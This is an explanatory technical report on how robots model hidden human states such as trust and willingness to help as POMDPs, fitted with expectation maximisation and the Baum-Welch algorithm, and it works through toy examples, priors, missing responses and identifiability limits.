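# Planning over hidden human states in human-robot interaction: learning the model by expectation maximisation and acting on beliefs

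## What does it mean to plan over a person's hidden state?

Planning over hidden human states is a method in human-robot interaction, the field that studies robots working with or near people. The designer picks something about the person that no sensor measures, such as trust, workload or willingness to help, and makes it a variable in a model. The robot keeps a probability for each possible value of the variable, revises those probabilities as the person acts, and uses them to choose its actions. The mathematics comes from operations research, and roboticists have long used it for navigation, where the hidden quantity is the robot's own position.

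*Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality* (Zahedi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in its experiments in which a person and a robot each collect their own tokens in a grid of rooms. Sometimes the doors trap one of them, who can get out only if the other enters the room. Suppose the person is stuck. The robot can stop collecting to free them, or it can carry on. Helping takes time, but it may be worthwhile if the person returns the favour when the robot gets stuck later. The robot can't see whether this person would. It sees only what the person does, and it finds out whether they help only in rounds when it needs rescuing itself.

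### From a Markov chain to a POMDP

The person's willingness to help, considered by itself, can be modelled as a Markov chain with two states, low (L) and high (H). A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present state. If the person in the game is highly willing to help now, how they became so makes no difference to what follows. This is a strong assumption about people. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) makes the same assumption about trust for a practical reason. A person's choice might depend on the whole history of the interaction, which grows without limit, so the paper uses trust as a compact approximation of that history.

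In a hidden Markov model, the states, here L and H, cannot be observed directly. We observe only an output, help or no help, whose probability depends on the state. In the standard version, the transition probabilities are fixed, so the robot's actions cannot change the person's willingness. Bengio and Frasconi removed this restriction in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*. In their input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM), both the transition and output probabilities depend on an input at each step. If the input is the robot's action, a rescue and a refusal can have different effects on the person.

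An IOHMM gives the probability of help after any sequence of robot actions, but it doesn't specify which sequences are better. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) fits an IOHMM to people supervising a robot that picks objects off shelves, then turns it into a planning problem by letting the robot choose the inputs it controls and adding a reward and a discount factor. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by the components below, and the discount factor is an additional parameter that sets how much future rewards count.

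| Component | Symbol | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| States | s | Willingness L or H, plus visible facts such as who is stuck |
| Actions | a | Assist or ignore |
| Transition model | T(s, a, s′) | Chance that willingness moves from s to s′ after action a |
| Observations | o | The person helps, or does not |
| Observation model | O(s′, a, o) | Chance of response o when willingness is now s′ |
| Reward | R(s, a) | Tokens gained, less the time a rescue costs |
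| Discount factor | γ, between 0 and 1 | Weight of the next round relative to this one |

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the interaction continues for another step with probability γ. A value of 0.9 corresponds to ten rounds on average. This matters when the partner is a person, because a robot that expects to meet someone only once has little reason to build goodwill with them. The designer sets that expectation through the choice of γ.

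Any action in a POMDP may change the state, bring in reward and affect what the robot finds out, and the planner weighs these effects together. A POMDP has no separate class of actions for gathering information.

Usually only a small part of the situation is hidden. The robot knows who is stuck and how many tokens remain. Ong, Png and colleagues, in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, named this arrangement the mixed-observability Markov decision process, or MOMDP. The state splits into a visible part x and a hidden part y, and the robot needs probabilities only for y. Their example is an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, or 12,500 combinations. If the vehicle can read its depth and orientation, it needs just 100 probabilities at any moment, one for each position. A model of a person can need even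 fewer. The model of Mangalindan and colleagues has eight states, which combine low or high trust, a good or bad last experience, and an easy or hard object. Only trust is hidden, so the robot needs just one probability to represent its uncertainty about the state.

### Updating the belief

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything it has done and seen. Kaelbling and colleagues explain why the robot should keep the whole distribution, not just its best guess. A robot that is 51 per cent sure of high willingness has the same best guess as one that is 99 per cent sure, but the first may benefit from finding out more before acting on it. They also note that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the robot's estimate of the present state, so the belief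 can replace the full record. Computing the belief correctly requires the right transition and observation models, which are hard to get for people.

A toy model shows the computation. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment.

| Willingness now | Chance of H next, after "assist" | Chance of H next, after "ignore" | Chance that the person helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (L) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
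| High (H) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.9 |

In each round the robot acts, the person's willingness may shift, and then the person has a chance to help. Let b(s) be the belief before the round. The robot first predicts. The person could have arrived at a new state s′ from any old state s, so the robot adds up the routes, each weighted by how probable it was:

predicted(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

Then it corrects. By Bayes' rule, the probability of s′ after response o is proportional to the predicted probability of s′ multiplied by the chance of that response in s′:

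b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · predicted(s′) ÷ P(o)

Here P(o) is the probability of the response, summed over all the new states, and dividing by it makes the beliefs add up to one.

If the belief in H starts at 0.5 and the robot assists, the predicted belief in H is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625. The probability that the person is in H and helps is then 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.5625, and the probability that they are in L and help is 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075. If the person helps, the new belief in H is therefore 0.5625 ÷ 0.6375, or about 0.88. If the person does not help, the corresponding probabilities are 0.0625 and 0.3, and the belief in H drops to about 0.17. The beliefs after "ignore" are calculated the same way.

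| Robot's action | Predicted belief in H | Chance of seeing help | Belief after help | Belief after no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | 0.625 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Ignore | 0.425 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

The belief rises from 0.5 to 0.625 because the transition model predicts a change in the person, and then from 0.625 to 0.88 because the robot learns from the person's response. If we average the corrected belief after "assist" over the two possible responses, weighting each by its probability, we get exactly 0.625 again. Responses therefore sharpen the belief, but only the transition model raises it on average.

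This matters most when the robot has no response to observe. In the game of Zahedi and colleagues, the robot learns nothing about the person's willingness from a round in which the person is stuck, so it has no observation with which to correct its prediction. In the toy model, if the robot always assists during a run of such rounds, the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.625, then to 0.71 and 0.76, approaching a limit of about 0.86. If the robot always ignores the person, the belief falls towards 0.20. If the transition probabilities are wrong, the belief will rise after every rescue whether or not the person has changed.

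Authors differ on the order of events within a round. Kaelbling and colleagues make the observation depend on the person's state after the action, as the toy model does, while Zahedi and colleagues make it depend on the state before the action. Converting the second kind of model into the first is possible but requires a larger state space. Readers comparing fitted probabilities across papers should check which order each paper uses.

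### Fixed traits and changing states

Some hidden quantities stay fixed while the robot interacts with a person. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014), the hidden quantity is a worker's "type", meaning which actions the worker would like the robot to take. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) models a driver as either aggressive or conservative and assumes that this does not change during a single encounter, so planning takes much less computation.

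Willingness in the toy model becomes a fixed trait if L always stays L and H always stays H. The prediction step then leaves the belief unchanged, so evidence accumulates. Starting from 0.5, the belief rises to 0.82 after one act of help, 0.95 after a second and 0.99 after a third. The robot can learn how willing the person is but can't change it. Its actions still matter, because some reveal more than others. In the driving study, a robot car that hangs back learns nothing, since the other driver keeps their speed. If it starts to edge into the lane, a conservative driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate.

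Unlike fixed traits, trust, workload and prosociality (the tendency to help others voluntarily) can change during the interaction, so old evidence about them becomes less useful over time. In the toy model, each "assist" shrinks any difference between two starting beliefs to 65 per cent of its size, so only about 12 per cent of it is left after five such rounds without observations. Because these states can change, the robot can also choose an action partly for the change it should cause in the person, which this report calls shaping.

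A model can contain both kinds. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), the hidden part consists of the person's current mode (roughly, how they are doing the task now) and their adaptability, which governs how likely they are to switch to the robot's mode.

Whether a quantity is treated as fixed or changing is often the modeller's decision, not a settled fact of psychology. Mangalindan and colleagues report that the classical research on reliability and workload treated trust as a static parameter, and that studies of how it evolves came later. Prosociality has also been modelled both ways. Zahedi and colleagues cite earlier work that models helpfulness as a latent trait, but they let it change in their own model. If the modeller fixes a quantity that really changes, the robot becomes overconfident and is slow to detect that the person has changed. Treating a fixed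 quantity as changeable seems worse for shaping, because the robot will spend effort trying to change something it cannot influence.

### Where the probabilities come from

For a long time, designers mostly set the model's numbers by hand. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) surveys the early systems. One was Pearl, a robot that guided nursing-home residents to their appointments and answered their questions. Another guided people with dementia through washing their hands, showed prompts when needed, and had hidden variables for their mental state. The survey found that, even in 2022, an expert typically specified all or part of the model.

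Chen, Hsu and Lee call handcrafting an accurate POMDP a major challenge. Few people can reliably estimate a number like the 0.30 in the toy model by intuition, and the number of probabilities grows quickly with the size of the model. Four hidden states and four robot actions already require 48 separate transition probabilities. Researchers therefore turned to data. Nikolaidis and colleagues sorted recorded work sequences into types using expectation maximisation, a fitting method that alternates between inferring the hidden values and re-estimating the probabilities.

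"Learned from data" covers two different procedures. In some studies, the state is hidden from the robot in use but not from the researchers in training. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had participants fill in a trust questionnaire after every step of a table-clearing task. In the driving study, ten participants were told to drive eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, so every run came with its label. Zahedi and colleagues and Mangalindan and colleagues fitted their models without such labels, estimating everything from behaviour. They use "trust" or "prosociality" as the name for a statistical state that accounts for that behaviour. Mangalindan and colleagues examine whether the name fits by comparing their estimates with participants' own reports.

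Some recent models still use hand-set numbers. In January 2026 Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, proposed a model for factory robots in which the hidden part is a worker's motivation and aggression, at three levels each. The model has 419,904 states, but only the nine combinations of motivation and aggression are hidden. The introduction discusses learning human models from observed data, but the case study is a simulation with no human data, and Yusuf, Nasir and Khan say they chose its parameter values "roughly", for demonstration only. They also set the robot's beliefs by hand. If the worker moves slowly, the robot puts 80 per cent on low motivation with low aggression and 10 per cent on each of two neighbouring combinations. If the worker moves fast, it puts 70 per cent on high motivation with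 high aggression, though the study does not test whether fast-moving workers are aggressive. The robot assigns these percentages directly from the observed speed instead of calculating them from a transition model and an observation model, so its previous action does not affect them.

Fitting would replace those percentages, but someone would still have to decide beforehand that there are two emotions with three levels each, and that body movement reveals them. The fitted models also depend on such decisions. Mangalindan and colleagues, for instance, decided before fitting their model that trust has two levels and that a robot's request for help with an easy object counts as a bad experience for the supervisor.

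## How does expectation maximisation learn a state that nobody observed?

After the designer fixes the lists of states, actions and responses, fitting estimates the initial probabilities π(s), the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) and the observation probabilities. In the toy model, a response depends only on the person's present willingness, so the observation probabilities can be written as O(s, o), the probability of response o in state s. The data consist of one log per person, which records alternating responses and robot actions (o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₙ) but not the person's willingness.

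The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which chooses the probabilities that make the logged responses most probable, given the robot's actions. Because the fit takes the actions as given, it needs no model of the logging policy, the rule by which the robot acted during data collection. This is safe as long as the policy used only logged information. If a concealed operator had instead steered the robot to rescue people who looked friendly, the fitted model would overstate how much being rescued makes people friendly, because those people were already friendly beforehand.

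### Why direct maximisation is hard

If the log included willingness, we could fit the model by counting, and lecture notes from the University of Illinois give the estimates as simple ratios. The estimate of T(L, assist, H) is the number of times a person went from L to H after the robot assisted, divided by the number of times the robot assisted a person in L.

Without that column, the likelihood has to allow for every sequence of states the person might have passed through:

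P(o | a; θ) = Σ π(s₁) O(s₁, o₁) · T(s₁, a₁, s₂) O(s₂, o₂) · … · T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ) O(sₙ, oₙ)

Here θ stands for all the unknown probabilities, and the sum runs over all state sequences s₁, …, sₙ. Four states and five rounds give 1,024 sequences. The supervision experiment of Mangalindan and colleagues had two trust levels and 71 trials per person, which gives more than 2 × 10²¹ sequences.

The number of sequences is manageable, because a recursion (given below) evaluates the whole sum for those 71 trials in a few hundred multiplications. The harder problem is that the logarithm of a sum of products doesn't split into separate terms, as the logarithm of a single product does. We therefore can't find the best value of each set of probabilities on its own, because the best transition probabilities depend on the observation probabilities and vice versa. If we knew the states, we could estimate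 the probabilities by counting, and if we knew the probabilities, we could infer the states. Expectation maximisation (EM) starts from a guess at the probabilities and alternates between these two steps.

### Why a round cannot lower the likelihood

It isn't obvious that this alternation leads anywhere, since each half relies on the other half's errors. The guarantee comes from a lower bound. Let z be a hidden sequence and q(z) any probability distribution over such sequences. Then

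log P(o | a; θ) ≥ Σ q(z) log [P(z, o | a; θ) ÷ q(z)]

This is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when q(z) is the posterior probability of z, meaning its probability given the logged data and the current θ.

The expectation step (E-step) sets q to that posterior, so the bound equals the log-likelihood at the current θ. The maximisation step (M-step) holds q fixed and chooses the θ that maximises the bound. This cannot lower the bound, which started equal to the log-likelihood and never exceeds it, so the log-likelihood cannot fall either. The M-step is also easy because, with q fixed, the logarithm applies to single products again. The maximising θ is given by ratios of counts, with each hidden sequence weighted by its posterior probability.

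Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, proved this for incomplete data in general. They also showed that the M-step only has to find a θ that raises the expected log-likelihood of the completed data, not the θ that maximises it. The theorem does not guarantee the best overall fit, and EM often settles on a local optimum. A rising likelihood also does not mean that the estimated probabilities are getting closer to the true ones, as the toy model will show.

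### The forward and backward passes

For a hidden Markov model, the E-step needs only the probability of each state at each time and of each pair of states at consecutive times. Two passes through the log compute these probabilities without listing every possible state sequence. EM with these passes is called the Baum-Welch algorithm. The version for POMDPs uses the transition probabilities for the robot's logged action at each step.

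The forward pass runs from the first response to the last:

α₁(s) = π(s) O(s, o₁) ÷ c₁

αₜ₊₁(s′) = O(s′, oₜ₊₁) · Σₛ T(s, aₜ, s′) αₜ(s) ÷ cₜ₊₁

This is the belief update from the previous section, so αₜ is the belief the robot would have held at time t. Each divisor c is the probability of one response given everything before it, and the product of the divisors is the likelihood of the whole log.

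The backward pass starts from βₙ(s) = 1 and runs the other way:

βₜ(s) = Σₛ′ T(s, aₜ, s′) O(s′, oₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(s′) ÷ cₜ₊₁

Up to scaling, βₜ(s) is the probability of all the later responses if the person was in s at time t. Combining the passes gives the posterior probability of a state, γ, and of a transition, ξ:

γₜ(s) = αₜ(s) βₜ(s)

ξₜ(s, s′) = αₜ(s) T(s, aₜ, s′) O(s′, oₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(s′) ÷ cₜ₊₁

Unlike α, γ also uses observations made after the moment being estimated. *Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models for Robot Navigation* (Koenig and Simmons) gives the example of a robot that drives three metres down a corridor and then meets a wall. The wall is strong evidence of where the robot was three metres earlier, but that evidence was not available at the time. In the same way, a refusal today is evidence about how willing the person was yesterday.

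The M-step treats these posteriors as fractional counts:

new π(s) = average of γ₁(s) over people

new T(s, a, s′) = sum of ξₜ(s, s′) ÷ sum of γₜ(s), over all steps before the last where the robot did a

new O(s, o) = sum of γₜ(s) where the response was o ÷ sum of γₜ(s) over all responses

In an IOHMM, the symbol a can stand for more than the robot's action. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) fitted an IOHMM to data from 16 people who each chose 60 times between sending a robot on a hospital delivery and steering it themselves. After a failure, the robot offered a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The model has a separate table of trust transitions for each of these messages, plus one for successful deliveries and one for manual control. The person's choice is therefore an output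 of the model in one trial and also helps determine which table governs the transition to the next. The algorithm can handle both roles without difficulty because the choice is recorded in the log.

### One round by hand

In one record from the toy model, the belief in H starts at 0.5, the person helps, the robot assists, and the person then does not help. This record has only two hidden states to fill in, so we can list all the possible sequences.

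| Willingness before and after the assist | Product of probabilities | Result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 0.04275 | 0.357 |
| H, L | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.01800 | 0.150 |
| L, H | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.1 | 0.00300 | 0.025 |
| L, L | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.70 × 0.8 | 0.05600 | 0.468 |

The four results add up to 0.11975, which is the likelihood of the record, and dividing each by that total gives its posterior.

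After the first response, the robot's belief that the person was in H was 0.82. Taking the later refusal into account lowers that belief to 0.357 + 0.150, or about 0.51, because the refusal has a probability of 0.135 if the person began in H and 0.59 if they began in L. The M-step then divides the probability of each transition by the probability of its starting state. The new estimate of the probability of staying in H after an assist is 0.357 ÷ 0.507, or about 0.70, and that of moving from L to H is 0.025 ÷ 0.493, or about 0.05.

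| Probability | Before | After one round on this record alone |
|---|---|---|
| H at the start | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| H to H after "assist" | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| L to H after "assist" | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Help in H | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Help in L | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The likelihood of the record rises from 0.120 to 0.255, slightly above the 0.254 that the bound guaranteed. The probabilities for "ignore" stay the same because there is no data to update them.

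Fractional counts keep in the calculation the possibility that the person started in H, which is slightly more likely than not. Counting only the single most probable sequence, here L, L, would discard that possibility. The record would then count as one complete transition from L to L and contribute nothing to the estimates for H.

If the old estimates were any good, the new ones describe people in general less well, because one record is too little data to support them. One model gives this record a probability of 1, the highest possible likelihood. In that model, the person starts in H, people in H always help, people in L never do, and a rescue always turns H into L. A robot that used this model would never rescue anyone to win goodwill.

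### Pooling, priors, restarts and stopping

The remedy is to use records from more people. Suppose a second person helps, receives assistance and helps again. For this record, the posterior of H, H is 0.894, and the probability that the person began in L is 0.095. Pooling adds the fractional counts of both records before dividing, which gives 0.89 for H to H and 0.15 for L to H. Fitting each person separately and averaging the results would give 0.35 for L to H, because the second person's own estimate is 0.66, even though it rests on a fractional count of less than 0.1 in L.

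Pooling assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities and differs only in which states they pass through. It can also still leave little data on rare events. In the experiment of Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot failed on 3 per cent of its attempts at easy objects. The study's design implies about 37 such failures among the 2,343 trials they used, and EM has to divide these between supervisors with high and low trust. They report the largest uncertainty for what happens to a low-trust supervisor after a bad experience with an easy object.

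When counts are small, a prior can steady them. Koenig and Simmons point out that after a single toss that lands heads, counting puts the probability of heads at 1. For their robot they used a Dirichlet prior, the standard prior for a set of probabilities that add up to one, which changes the transition update to

new T(s, a, s′) = [k · T₀(s, a, s′) + sum of ξₜ(s, s′)] ÷ [k + sum of γₜ(s)]

T₀ is the estimate before learning, and k is the number of observations it counts as. With k = 1, the value Koenig and Simmons chose, the single record above moves the H-to-H probability only to 0.87 and the L-to-H probability to 0.22. Dempster and colleagues showed that the guarantee then applies to the likelihood multiplied by the prior, which no round can lower.

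A stated prior may have no effect, though. When expectation maximisation is used to find the most probable parameters, a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter α adds α − 1 to every count. Zahedi and colleagues report α = 1, which would add nothing and make the fit plain maximum likelihood. They write that they "initialized" the algorithm with these priors, so the Dirichlet distribution may only have supplied starting values.

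Locatelli, Hommersom and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Guided POMDP Learning for Data-Efficient Modeling in Healthcare*, measured how much an informative prior can help. They simulated patients who were healthy, sick or critical, and a clinician who either waited or treated. From three records of five steps each, standard EM ended at a distance of 0.43 from the true transition probabilities, and EM with counts added from a model of expert knowledge ended at 0.18. With ten records and noisy measurements, the gap nearly closed, at 0.29 against 0.26. The test favoured the prior, however, because the expert model had been trained on a larger data set from the same simulator. A psychologist asked how rescues affect willingness would have no such data set to draw on.

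The starting values also matter. If H and L begin with identical transition and observation probabilities, no response can distinguish them, so EM will never separate them. Koenig and Simmons therefore added a little noise to their initial model. Zahedi and colleagues fitted each version of their model from 30 random starts. The usual practice is to keep the run with the highest likelihood, and the next section discusses how far that choice can be trusted. A probability that starts at zero stays at zero, because ξ contains it as a factor. Koenig and Simmons used this to rule out impossible moves, such as a jump to a distant corridor. It is risky in a model of a person, because if the designer sets the probability of recovering from low trust to zero, EM cannot learn from the data that people recover.

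Programs commonly stop when a round improves the log-likelihood by less than some small threshold. This rule is less reliable when more information is missing, because Dempster and colleagues showed that EM then converges more slowly. In their example, a count of 197 animals in which one of four categories combines two that were not counted separately, each round cut the remaining error to about 13 per cent of what it had been. At that rate, the distance still to go is about 15 per cent of the last step. If each round only cut the error to 99 per cent, the distance still to go would be 99 times the last step, and a program that stopped because its steps were small would stop far too early.

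### Rounds without a response

In the game of Zahedi and colleagues, the log contains a robot action but no response for each round in which the person is stuck. The only change the algorithm needs is to drop the factor O(s′, oₜ₊₁) from both passes and from ξ for these rounds, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for every state. The M-step re-estimates the observation probabilities only from rounds with a response.

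The transition model can't learn an action's effect from a log that ends with that action. If we delete the refusal from the single record, the log ends after the person helps and the robot assists. The four products become 0.4275, 0.0225, 0.03 and 0.07. The new H to H is 0.4275 ÷ 0.45, which is 0.95, and the new L to H is 0.03 ÷ 0.10, which is 0.30. Both estimates are unchanged. If we had started from 0.6 and 0.1, they would have stayed there instead, because the M-step returns the starting probabilities when the log contains nothing about the effect of the assist. This is the extreme case of the missing information that slows EM down.

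Suppose the log continues, so that the person helps, the robot assists, the person has no chance to respond, the robot assists again, and the person then refuses. The refusal gives some information about the silent round, but it is weaker evidence there because the person may have changed again in between. The fractional counts from the silent round alone would put the probability of moving from H to H at 0.81 and from L to H at 0.09. Those from the transition just before the refusal give 0.70 and 0.05, as in the original record. Together, the counts give 0.76 and 0.07.

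The design of the game suits this. Each of the 540 people played five rounds on one of six schedules, and every schedule has three rounds in which the person could help and two in which the robot could. All six end with a round in which the person could help, so a response follows every rescue. A log that ended with a rescue would add nothing to the estimate of that rescue's effect.

Zahedi and colleagues compute the transition posterior for a silent round as b(s) · T(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ÷ β(s), but they also use b for the robot's running belief. The formula is correct if b is γ, the probability with hindsight. An implementer who used the running belief instead would give some rounds too much weight and others too little.

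Leaving out the missing factor also assumes that the response is "missing at random", as Dempster and colleagues require. Roughly, this means that it isn't missing because of what its value would have been. Zahedi and colleagues meet this condition for the silent rounds because they fixed the schedules in advance and assigned them at random. The condition would fail if people tended to abandon the game when their willingness was low. Whole records can also be missing. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded 6 of their 39 participants for reasons that included inattention and constant phone-checking. Such exclusions are ordinary practice, but they removed cases of high trust from the data if supervisors looked at their phones because they trusted the robot, as they may have.

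### Where the method came from

The mathematics predates its use in robotics by decades. Baum and Petrie (1966), in *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains*, studied how to estimate a chain seen only through its outputs, and Leonard Baum and three co-authors published the maximisation technique in 1970. Lloyd Welch, for whom the algorithm is also named, described it much later. According to the catalogue entry for Welch (2003), the work was done at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation serving the US government, and remained confidential for many years. Speech recognition was an early application. *An Introduction to the Application of the Theory of Probabilistic Functions* (1983) traces the systems of James Baker and of a group at IBM to Baum's theory.

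Dempster and colleagues wrote that others had already proposed EM many times in special circumstances. They credited Baum's group with the central inequality, though the group apparently had not recognised how general its argument was. Dempster and colleagues added the general form and the name.

Two further steps led to models that a robot can plan with. One was the IOHMM, which Bengio and Frasconi fitted by treating the path through the states as missing data in the sense of Dempster and colleagues. They also allowed for outputs that appear only at some steps. A journal version, *Input-Output HMMs for Sequence Processing*, followed in 1996. The other step was to learn POMDPs for robots. In 1992 Lonnie Chrisman had a simulated robot learn a probabilistic model of situations that its sensors could not tell apart, such as having a battery charger behind it or not. In 1996 Koenig and Simmons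 applied an extended Baum-Welch algorithm to Xavier, an office delivery robot. They tested it in a simulation of Xavier with 2,472 states. After the robot had driven each corridor five times, the algorithm adjusted the model's corridor lengths, movement errors and sensor errors together.

Xavier's hidden state was its position. The experimenters knew the true corridor lengths, so they could check the learned lengths against them. The same algorithm can estimate a person's willingness, but that estimate can't be checked this way because there is no true value to compare it with.

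### Continuous states and signals

Two levels of trust are a simplification, and some models instead treat trust as a number on a scale. If that number changes linearly with the robot's actions, with Gaussian noise in both the changes and the measurements, expectation maximisation follows the same steps with different calculations. The forward pass becomes the Kalman filter, which tracks a mean and a variance instead of a list of probabilities. The backward pass becomes Kalman smoothing, which revises those means and variances using later data. The M-step becomes a regression of each state on the previous state and action, using expected values and allowing for their uncertainty. Aggoun, Elliott and Moore (1995), in *A Measure Change Derivation of Continuous State Baum-Welch Estimators*, derived forward and backward recursions for continuous states that correspond to those of Baum and Welch.

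Continuous signals are easier to add. Suppose the log records how many seconds the person takes to come to the robot's aid. Each willingness state then has its own distribution of response times, for instance a Gaussian over the logarithm of the time. The density of this distribution replaces O(s, o) in both passes. In the M-step, the new mean for H is the average of the logarithms of all the recorded times, weighted by γₜ(H), and the variance is computed with the same weights. Locatelli and colleagues use this update for symptoms and test results. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Multivariate Mixture Observations of Markov Chains*, by Juang, Levinson and Sondhi, extends the estimation to mixtures of Gaussians for signals that a single Gaussian fits badly.

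With a continuous signal, EM can also fail by fitting one state's curve to a single response time. As the curve narrows around that point, the density there grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. This may have happened in the smallest experiment of Locatelli and colleagues, where the measured divergence between standard EM's estimate and the true distribution for sick patients was infinite. A lower limit on the variance, or a prior, prevents the curve from collapsing.

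## How much can logged data tell us about the hidden state?

EM outputs a set of probabilities but doesn't show whether they are right. Another set may fit the log better, or may fit it equally well but lead the robot to a different plan.

### Local optima

EM increases the likelihood step by step from its starting values, so those values determine which peak it reaches. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm* (Yang, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2015) describes a bad case in which the likelihood has many peaks far from the highest one, and EM reaches the highest peak only if it starts very close to it.

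They also prove that one simple model avoids this trap. It has two states, and the responses are measurements with Gaussian noise whose means are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Suppose the true mean is 1 in H and −1 in L. If the noise is small enough relative to the gap between the means, Baum-Welch gets close to the true values from any starting guess for H between 0.75 and 1.25. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the record's length. A starting guess of zero fails because it makes the two states identical.

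Someone fitting a model of trust doesn't know the true parameter values, so they can't check whether their starting values are close enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no responses or states that differ in how long they last. It helps to explain why Baum-Welch often works when the states produce very different behaviour, but it can't be used to confirm that a particular fit is accurate.

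The practical remedy is to restart from many random values and compare the runs. If they end at different likelihoods, some of them stopped at local optima. It is sensible to keep the run with the highest likelihood, especially if many starts reach it, though a higher peak may remain unfound. If several runs share the highest likelihood but give different probabilities, more restarts won't show which are right, because they all fit the logged data equally well.

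### Naming the states

If we exchange the labels H and L everywhere in the toy model, including in the table for each robot action, every prediction stays the same, so a disagreement only about labels is harmless. Statisticians call this exchange label swapping. Two states can be numbered in two equivalent ways, and four states in 24.

EM therefore returns "state 1" and "state 2", and the researcher names them. In the toy model, the state with a 0.9 chance of help is the obvious candidate for "high willingness". Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, point out that this matching works if each state has a known pattern of responses or transitions, even an approximate one. Locatelli and colleagues matched their fitted states to "healthy", "sick" and "critical" by hand, but they had simulated the patients and could look up the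 true distributions. With people, the choice can be less clear. If one state brings more frequent help and the other brings faster help, which one is called "high willingness" depends on which behaviour the researcher thinks willingness should produce.

Researchers also need to match the state labels across fits before combining them. Averaging two fits with opposite labels would give a help probability of 0.55 in both states.

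### Different parameters, same data

Other ties do matter. If every record consists of a response, an assist and a second response, the toy model and the alternative below predict exactly the same data.

| Probability | Toy model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| H at the start | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| H to H after "assist" | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| L to H after "assist" | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Help in H | 0.90 | 1 |
| Help in L | 0.20 | 0 |

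Under both models, the person helps twice with probability 0.43, only the first time with 0.12, only the second time with 0.21, and never with 0.24. The models differ in how often a rescue makes an unwilling person willing, but we could not tell them apart even with a million such records. The model has five unknowns, and the four outcome probabilities provide only three independent values because they must add up to one.

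The two models make different predictions about a third response, after another assist. Suppose the person's second response was a refusal. In the alternative model, that refusal reveals the state completely, so the chance of help next time is 0.46 whatever happened before. In the toy model, it is 0.58 if the person helped at first and 0.44 if they did not. This dependence on the first response is evidence that the state is hidden, and two responses are too few to show it.

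Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give a general condition. Take a hidden Markov model with r states and κ possible responses, and suppose we know the exact probabilities of all sequences of 2k + 1 consecutive responses. These determine the parameters, up to label swapping, if

(k + κ − 1 choose κ − 1) ≥ r

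The proof keeps only the hidden state in the middle of the sequence. Given that state, the earlier responses, the middle response and the later responses are independent of one another. Their joint probabilities form a three-way table, and an older theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives conditions under which such a table has only one decomposition.

For yes-or-no responses, the condition requires 2r − 1 consecutive responses for r states, which means three for two states, five for three and seven for four. More detailed records reduce the number needed. If the log distinguishes prompt help, late help and no help, three responses are enough for three states, and five are enough for up to six. In Zahedi and colleagues' game, each player gave three yes-or-no responses, which would satisfy the condition for two states but not for three.

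The theorem assumes a known number of states, a chain that has settled into its long-run distribution and no robot actions. For the two-state toy model, the same grouping around the middle state works without the last two assumptions. With more states, varied robot actions may supply information not covered by the theorem, so having fewer than 2r − 1 responses is a reason for caution but doesn't prove failure.

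The result is also "generic", meaning that it can fail for exceptional parameter values, which together have zero volume. If H and L had the same chance of help, for example, no one could infer the transitions between them from any record. Allman and colleagues argue that analysts are unlikely to encounter such exceptions. That is reasonable for parameter values that arise naturally, but a designer can build an exception into the model by giving two states the same response probabilities.

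*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three positions in a row, two of which produce the same observations under every action. In one version of the system, a particular action moves it from the middle position to the left end with probability 0.5. In a second version, with states numbered to match the first, that probability is 0.475 and there are small differences elsewhere. Both versions give every observation sequence the same probability under every sequence of actions, so no experiment could distinguish them.

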